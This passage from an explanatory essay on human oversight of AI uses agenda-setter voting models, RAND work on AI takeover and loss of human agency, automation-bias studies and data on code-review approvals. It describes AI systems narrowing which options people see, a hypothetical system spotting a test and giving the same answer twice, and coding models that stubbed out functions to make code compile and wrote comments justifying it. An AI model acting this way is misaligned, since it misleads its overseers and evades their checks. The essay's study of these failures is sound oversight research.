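- The process must have a deadline. When talks can continue indefinitely, the possibility of reopening any decision severely limits the setter.
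- The setter must be able to choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote.

A budget alone usually fails the first condition. Once spending is at the board's ideal of 100 million, no majority will join the setter in raising it. But in the standard model of voting on policy, a choice involving three or more separate issues almost always meets the condition. A setter can also create a manipulable choice by adding payments to a proposal, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. The setter could therefore benefit from combining the barrier with harbour fees and a new road, even if the town has already settled both.

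The town could respond by voting on each issue separately, or by making the setter publish all her proposals before the first vote. Advance publication would limit her to the small barrier in the example with four plans. But it can also help the setter. In another of Ali and colleagues' examples, she gets her favourite plan only if she can fix the sequence in advance. The town could also drop the deadline, but the winter storms will arrive even if the board hasn't finished.

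This theorem assumes voters who can predict every later vote, and real board members would make mistakes. But it shows that foresight alone would not protect them. The number of rounds may also matter more with AI. Ali and colleagues note that a legislature can consider new proposals only so fast, which limits how many rounds fit before a deadline. An AI system could have its next proposal ready minutes after each vote, so only the board's time would limit the rounds.

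### When voters cannot read the proposal

The voters in both of these models understand the proposals, but the town board cannot tell whether the foundations will hold. In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) considers voters who know the fallback well but cannot observe what the setter has proposed. If the proposal's content cannot affect their votes, the setter has no reason to compromise and proposes exactly what she wants.

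Suppose the board's ideal spending is 100 million, the setter's is 180 million, and the fallback is 40 million. A board that could read the proposal would accept at most 160 million, which is as far from its ideal as the fallback is, so it would reject 180 million. But suppose the board cannot tell what the real cost will be, and thinks 120 and 180 million equally likely. It then expects spending to be 50 million from its ideal on average, compared with 60 million under the fallback, so it votes yes and gets 180 million. Of the 80 million by which spending exceeds the board's ideal, 60 million comes from agenda control and 20 million from ignorance.

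Lupia shows that voters can learn from a simple clue, such as whether the setter paid to make a proposal. If proposing is expensive, the setter will do it only for a substantial change, so voters who are nearly satisfied with the present situation can safely vote no. He tested this in laboratory elections. When voters received no clue, 67 per cent of their votes were the ones they should have cast with full information, and the informed majority's choice won 55 per cent of the elections. Knowing that the setter had paid improved individual votes only modestly, to 73 per cent, but the majority's choice then won 86 per cent of the elections. With full information, the figures were 95 and 92.5 per cent. Since AI systems write so cheaply, a town that wanted this clue would have to charge a fee for each submission.

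Voters can also learn from endorsements. In Lupia's model, a perfectly reliable endorser tells them in which direction the proposal would move policy. This stops the setter if she wants to move policy in the opposite direction from the majority. But the board already wants to spend more than 40 million, so learning that the proposal does so wouldn't help it tell 120 million from 180 million. To help the board, an endorser would have to say whether the proposal was better than the fallback. Even then, the board might learn only that it should reject the proposal, since an endorsement doesn't give it a better one to vote on. The endorser must also be reliable, a problem Lupia later examined with McCubbins in work on trusting advisers.

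Voters who don't read the proposal do best if they learn what the setter ideally wants, because they can then work out what she must have proposed and never vote by mistake. Evidence about an AI system's aims could therefore be as useful to the board as an explanation of its design. People can often guess what a school superintendent wants, but as the vault example shows, an AI system's aims may be much harder to discover.

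### Better choices for the board

The most direct remedy is a better fallback. The town could have human engineers prepare a conventional design before it asks the AI system for one, and resolve to build the engineers' design if the board rejects the system's proposal. The engineers' design might be somewhat worse and never be built, but it would still limit what the proposer could obtain. The town would have to pay for this design and keep people who could build it. If it relies on AI designers until its last engineer retires, a fallback worth 90 million may fall in value to 40 million. The board would then lose power even if it could still judge every proposal perfectly. An AI system that also maintained the existing defences could influence the fallback itself, which Romer and Rosenthal's model rules out.

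Another remedy is to let the board amend proposals. If it can change the budget, it will replace 160 million with 100 million. This works for matters that members understand, such as the budget or the months when the harbour must stay open, but their amendments could easily make the foundations worse. Open amendments can also prevent a decision. In the example with four plans, the dykes beat the old wall, the small barrier beats the dykes, the large barrier beats the small one, and the old wall beats the large barrier. If anyone could propose a change at any time, the board might keep replacing one plan with another until the deadline. Romer and Rosenthal say an advantage of a controlled agenda is that it always produces a decision.

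Rival proposers could help without requiring the board to design anything. Schattschneider relied on this remedy in national politics. He located democracy in the competition between parties, not inside them, according to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes on his book *Party Government*. If two companies can each submit a plan, an offer of 160 million loses to one of 150 million, which loses to one of 140 million, and so on until one company offers 100 million. This works even if both companies would like to spend more, as long as each would rather win a small contract than lose a large one.

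Competition is less effective if the rivals collude or overlook the same things. Two systems that design barriers might compete on price, but neither would suggest moving the lowest streets uphill. Residents could raise that option if they had the right to start a vote themselves. In *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, McKay discusses a proposal of this kind, the "censure of the people" by the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. The right to start a vote would go further than Pettit's editorial power, which lets people challenge a plan but not propose their own. Residents would probably still ask an AI system to turn their idea into a workable plan, but they would have chosen the question themselves.

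### Counting who can decide

If AI systems gradually take over the writing of proposals, nobody may notice when people lose control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes ways to measure the change. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive.

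In a board of seven that decides by majority, any four members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are 35 such coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They describe three ways in which AI can reduce people's collective control:

- Disenfranchisement removes people from decisions. If the town cuts its board to three members, any two can decide, and only three minimal coalitions remain.
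- AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a part in the decision. If the town keeps its seven members and adds two AI members with votes, a majority needs five of the nine. There are now 126 minimal coalitions, but only 21 of them consist entirely of people.
- AI agenda control lets AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

The effects of agenda control are the hardest to see in the voting rules. The board still has seven human members and 35 minimal coalitions. But if ten designs are possible, the board could compare 45 pairs, and a system that presents only two designs lets it decide between just one of those pairs. Boudreaux says in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people would not know about the options the AI had left out. To detect agenda control, an auditor would have to record who chose the two designs as well as who voted on them.

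Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of this erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Whether that is alarming depends on who belongs to the coalition. It is alarming if the members are AI systems, but a seven-member board that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, the full board. Boudreaux argues that people might be unable to leave an end state with AI in control because the AI systems would have to give the power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

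Boudreaux suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide a range of decisions AI systems make. The override rate may fall because the recommendations have improved, but it can also be zero when the proposer has the most power. In Romer and Rosenthal's basic model, a setter who knows what the voters will accept never asks for more than that, so they never reject her proposals.

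RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people. For the town, this check might have human engineers run the flood gates for a week each year, which would both test the fallback and keep it credible.

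### When an AI system acts like a setter

The setter in these models wants a different outcome than the voters do, but an AI system may have no such conflict of interest. If it aims to propose whatever the board would most like, it will propose 100 million no matter how bad the fallback is. A monopoly on proposals is then much less dangerous, although the system can still misjudge what the board wants.

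Training a system to win approval does not guarantee this aim. With a fallback of 40 million, the board accepts any budget between 40 and 160 million, so a system rewarded only for approval has no reason to prefer 100 million to 150 million. Its choice may depend on other features of its training, such as the designs it has seen most often. If it is unsure how much the board wants to spend, the safest proposal is one that barely improves on the fallback. A proposal of 45 million passes as long as the board's ideal is above 42.5 million, while a proposal of 100 million passes only if the ideal is above 70 million. The board could therefore end up with a plan that is too small rather than too large.

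The table below shows what different proposers would get from the same board. In the last row, the system's only information is that the board wants to spend more than the fallback.

| What the proposer aims for | Fallback of 40 million | Fallback of 90 million |
|---|---|---|
| The largest possible budget | 160 | 110 |
| A budget of 130 million | 130 | 110 |
| The board's ideal | 100 | 100 |
| Approval, knowing the board's ideal | Anything from 40 to 160 | Anything from 90 to 110 |
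| Approval, not knowing the board's ideal | Just above 40 | Just above 90 |

Training on comparisons between pairs of plans gives a system more guidance about the budget, because people prefer a plan that costs 100 million to one that costs 150 million. It doesn't help the system choose between foundations that look equally sound to the people comparing them.

An AI system with no stake in the decision can also serve someone who has one. Its developer may earn more from maintaining a large barrier than a small one. The mayor may ask the system for ten designs and show the board only the one he likes. The mayor is then the setter, and the system only drafts for him. A system that cares about the town may also become a setter if it gives more weight to flood safety than the residents do, as the sincere superintendent did.

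The town could test for this behaviour by asking the system for the same plan twice, telling it first that the town will spend 40 million if the board refuses, and then that it will spend 90 million. A system that served the board's wishes would propose about the same budget both times, while one that maximised spending would lower its request from 160 to 110 million. Some difference can have innocent reasons, for instance if part of the old wall is worth keeping, and a system that recognised the test could give the same answer twice. The test would also miss any option the system left out both times, such as moving the lowest streets uphill.

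## What human reviewers do in practice

A better fallback and rival designs give a board more options, but somebody still has to read the designs. People in the experiments with assisted judges knew that judging was their task, while reviewers at work usually have other things to do. Most of what reaches these reviewers is sound, and they rarely learn whether a particular approval was a mistake. Studies of radiologists, programmers and others give a better idea of how much judgement people exercise under these conditions.

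### Automation bias

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice. A board member might skip pier four because the AI system gave no warning about it, or distrust his own measurement because the system's figure differs.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice on 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestions, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

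By these numbers, the inexperienced readers were right about 62 per cent of the time overall, but would have scored 70 per cent by copying every suggestion. Even the very experienced readers, at about 71 per cent, were barely more accurate than the system alone. The drop also includes the loss of good advice, so it overstates the harm compared with having no advice.

Part of the problem may arise with any advice, not just advice from AI. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the readers less accurate whichever label it had.

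*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older criminal justice experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave participants a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to decide. Participants who saw the score still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. Green later argued for moving the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

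Green and Chen's participants were online workers, not judges, which may have greatly affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. All four studies without the bias tested experts on work that resembled their own, and where other studies did find bias among such experts, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's output. The radiologists are a strong counterexample because they were experts doing a familiar task, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

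### Approving an agent's requests

AI coding agents have produced a large record of users approving individual actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of the commands were safe.

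Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. They refused the dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time. If they approved ordinary requests as often as other users do, which is 97 per cent of the time, their approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11 per cent (0.864/0.97 ≈ 0.89), so it was very weak evidence that the command was safe.

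The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This looks like vigilance decline, where people notice less the longer they keep watch. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, whose sessions may have differed in other ways.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005, cited in *Counting the Bandages*, 2026). Dangerous requests should become rarer as AI systems improve, so reviewers may become more likely to miss those that remain.

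An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. The comparison also does not include how often the check blocks safe commands.

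Users scrutinise some decisions much more closely than others. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may mean only that the user wants something different, but it shows that people don't approve everything out of habit. A plan concerns the user's goals, which the user knows more about than the agent does.

Many users stop approving individual actions. An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this rises to over 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5 to 9 per cent.

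In Baum and Laux's terms, these users are exchanging a gate for a switch. The interruptions suggest that some of them are still watching, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Growing trust may not fully explain the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

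### When the work doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers each opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

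The number of reviewers did not keep up. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of developers who reviewed them rose by only half. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

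Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so the figures do not show how many of these approvals were rubber stamps.

The company's usual indicators of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that were merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

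A stable merge rate is very weak evidence of how carefully people review, because reviewers who approve nine in ten changes may be choosing carefully or not looking at all. Reversals are more informative, since they usually happen after somebody notices a problem. If the company had suddenly started accepting a lot of obviously broken code, reversals should have increased.

A gradual decline in review quality might barely change the reversal rate, however. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed changes contain a serious hidden fault and careful reviewers stop four in five of those, so about 1 per cent of accepted changes are faulty. If the reviewers start approving everything, that share rises to 5 per cent. But if only one hidden fault in twenty leads to a prompt reversal, the reversal rate rises by just 0.2 percentage points. A security hole that nobody has exploited, or code that will be hard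 to maintain in three years, would not show up in the reversal rate.

A flat reversal rate also does not show whether human or automated reviewers kept quality up. The automated reviewers may have found the faults that people no longer looked for, in which case the company lost little by using fewer human reviews. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they accept that there may be hidden harms.

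Human review has also declined in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues counted reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent for those without. The second fall occurred either because reviewers were busier overall or because much AI use leaves no trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

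Reviewers are not always more lenient with AI's work, though. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, even though they were merged faster. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author. Volume may therefore explain the thinner review better than trust in AI.

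### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how 535,496 lines of Zig became a change that added over a million lines, in 11 days and with one supervising engineer. To read all of it in that time, he would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He instead relied on several kinds of check:

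| Check | What it covered | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Whether the code followed the language's rules, including many about memory | Valid code that did the wrong thing |
| Bun's existing tests | Over a million checks of what the program did | Behaviour that no test covered |
| AI reviewers | Each change, with at least two reviewers told to look for faults | Faults that the models failed to recognise |
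| Sumner | The translation guide, the work process, whether the tests really ran, and a lot of the code | Faults in lines he did not read |

The AI reviewers saw the code change but not the reasoning of the model that wrote it. In one case, they found code that would have freed the same memory twice, although it had compiled without errors.

Sumner spent much of his effort on the process. When he asked the models to make the code compile, they replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the models stopped doing this within hours. His oversight went well beyond approving or rejecting the work, because he could change its content without editing it line by line.

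The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One was a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects. Another removed a necessary step from the released program but not from the version developers use for testing.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge of the result. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

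This project was unusually easy to check because the tests already existed and almost any difference from the old program's behaviour was a mistake. Sumner also accepted the code weeks before the planned release, so there was time to fix it. A new flood barrier has no earlier version to compare it with, and the town can't put up a temporary one to test first.

### Whether approving erodes skill

Sumner could supervise the translation because he had written the first version of Bun himself. Someone who has only ever approved AI-written code might not have noticed the empty functions. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people who oversee AI instead of doing the work themselves lose the practice that keeps them able to oversee it. For example, a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts may eventually stop noticing strategic omissions.

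The article makes an argument and reports no measurements, but some experiments are relevant. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on software developers learning to use an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not make them significantly faster. Reading and debugging are the skills a reviewer needs. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less and felt less ownership of their essays.

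These results show that people may fail to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already have. A young engineer who joins the town after AI took over design may never learn to judge foundations, while an engineer with thirty years of experience might retain that ability for a long time. The participants also used AI for their own work, whereas a reviewer judges work someone else directed.

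Some researchers say their own habits have changed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore. This is one person's testimony, and someone who looks at less code may still be able to understand it.

A more direct test would randomly assign experienced engineers either to review designs full time or to keep producing a fifth of the designs without AI. After a year, both groups would look for faults in the same designs. If the full-time reviewers found fewer faults, the town could justify paying its engineers to do some work an AI system could do more cheaply.

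### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight while they are in use. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in her legal summary for *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) that the aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to intervene, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.

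The developer must decide what measures this requires and either build them into the system or tell the organisation using it how to carry them out. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations and stay alert to automation bias.

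These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law had postponed the high-risk requirements. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

When they do apply, it will be hard to show that oversight works. An organisation can document a training course or a stop button much more easily than it can document that its reviewers are alert. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse every request, and most of them still approved the dangerous one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, warn that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system look safe without evidence that the human improves its decisions. The phrase can also have legal consequences, because some rights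 under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators reply that a token review does not avoid those rules, but they need some way to recognise one. They could ask companies what share of planted faults their reviewers catch.

### What helps reviewers

Making people accountable can help. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who considered themselves accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, according to Bodkin and colleagues. What people are accountable for matters too. If a town blames its building board for delays but never for bad foundations, accountability may encourage the board to approve plans quickly.

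Reviewers also need a realistic idea of how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* reports an experiment with AI reviewers in which 30 per cent of the drafts contained an error. Reviewers who were told the true rate looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3 per cent looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Human reviewers may respond differently, but the result suggests that a system's claims about its own reliability can weaken the review of its work.

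Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors are a good way to measure whether reviewers are paying attention, but it did not test whether planting errors regularly keeps people alert. *Counting the Bandages* cautions that planted errors can overstate how many real ones reviewers would find. The town's trial, with planted faults in 20 of 40 designs, would make faults far more common than in real work, and board members would probably look harder for them. The town should therefore plant faults rarely, mix them with ordinary work and make some of them subtle.

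The same paper recommends roughly 3/*q* audits without an error before skipping review altogether, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of one in 100, that means about 300 audits, which the town could complete in a few months for tide forecasts but never for barriers.

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is worth trying because wrong prompts from older computer systems made readers of medical images miss cancers they had found unaided. A recorded first reading would at least show the disagreement. The benefit is uncertain, however, because Recchia and colleagues found no gain in average accuracy among the few people who never saw the AI's answer. A board with no engineers would also have little to record about the foundations.

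Limits on workload address the decline in reviewers' alertness over time, but Anthropic's figures suggest they would not be enough. Even if the testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would still have approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review, decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track which code nobody reads any more.

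Asking people fewer, larger questions may help more, as the difference between permission requests and plans suggests. Researchers could test this by giving one group of programmers 50 separate requests and another group five plans that cover the same work. They could include the same dangerous step in both versions and count how many people in each group stopped it.
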